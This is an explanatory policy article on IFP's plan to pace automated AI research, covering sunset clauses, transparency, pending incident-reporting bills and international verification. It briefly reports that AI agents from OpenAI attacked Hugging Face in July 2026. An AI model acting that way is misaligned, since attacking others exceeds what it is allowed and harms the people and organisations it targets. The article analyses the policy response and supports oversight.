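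A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This suits a numerical threshold such as 10^26, which will need revisiting anyway. It is riskier for an entire duty, such as incident reporting, because opponents would only need to block a renewal, which is usually easier than repealing a law. The duty could also lapse because Congress was busy with something else. Legislators could avoid this by letting the threshold expire while the duty continued under a default set by an agency.

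Leicht is more positive about transparency rules, whistleblower protection and similar measures that don't depend on how developers build their models. These measures stay useful as the technology changes, and they help officials see where it is going. He doubts they are enough, and he considers it bad politics to call AI the most dangerous technology in history and then ask only for reporting requirements.

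### What was ready in July 2026

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify what pacing would involve.

IFP tried to turn the request into a plan. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from that research. Those resources could go to safety work, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or useful products based on existing models. AI could still progress faster than it does today.

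IFP chose the plan's 23 preparatory measures partly because they would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. One would have the federal testing centre write guidelines for a period of very rapid improvement. IFP thinks the main benefit would be to make officials and companies work out beforehand what they would do the day after a sudden jump in capabilities, much as exercises do for emergency services. It doesn't expect anyone to follow the guidelines to the letter.

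Lawmakers had drafted some of the legislation by the time of the attack. Members of Congress had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, which would cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and would require a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. A bill to protect whistleblowers dated from May 2025. IFP still listed all three as bills in August, and the state laws did not cover the attack.

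Other preparations were much further behind. IFP found that companies and the government had not agreed on any guidelines for managing a burst of automated progress, and that the government lacked the institutions to follow technical developments fully. Ordinary legal threats might be enough to enforce a domestic limit, but an international limit would need a way to check that foreign developers were complying. Shavit had described such a system in March 2023. More than three years later, IFP was still proposing a consortium to build prototypes, competitions with prizes, and a first data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify.

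July 2026 was the kind of occasion Kingdon described, with public attention, bills in Congress and company employees asking for action. What followed suggests that having a drafted solution is not enough, at least in the first weeks. IFP worries about what politicians would do after a worse incident if the careful options were still unfinished, and gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of a crude response. Legislators could write that ban without an agreed capability test, risk threshold or verification system.
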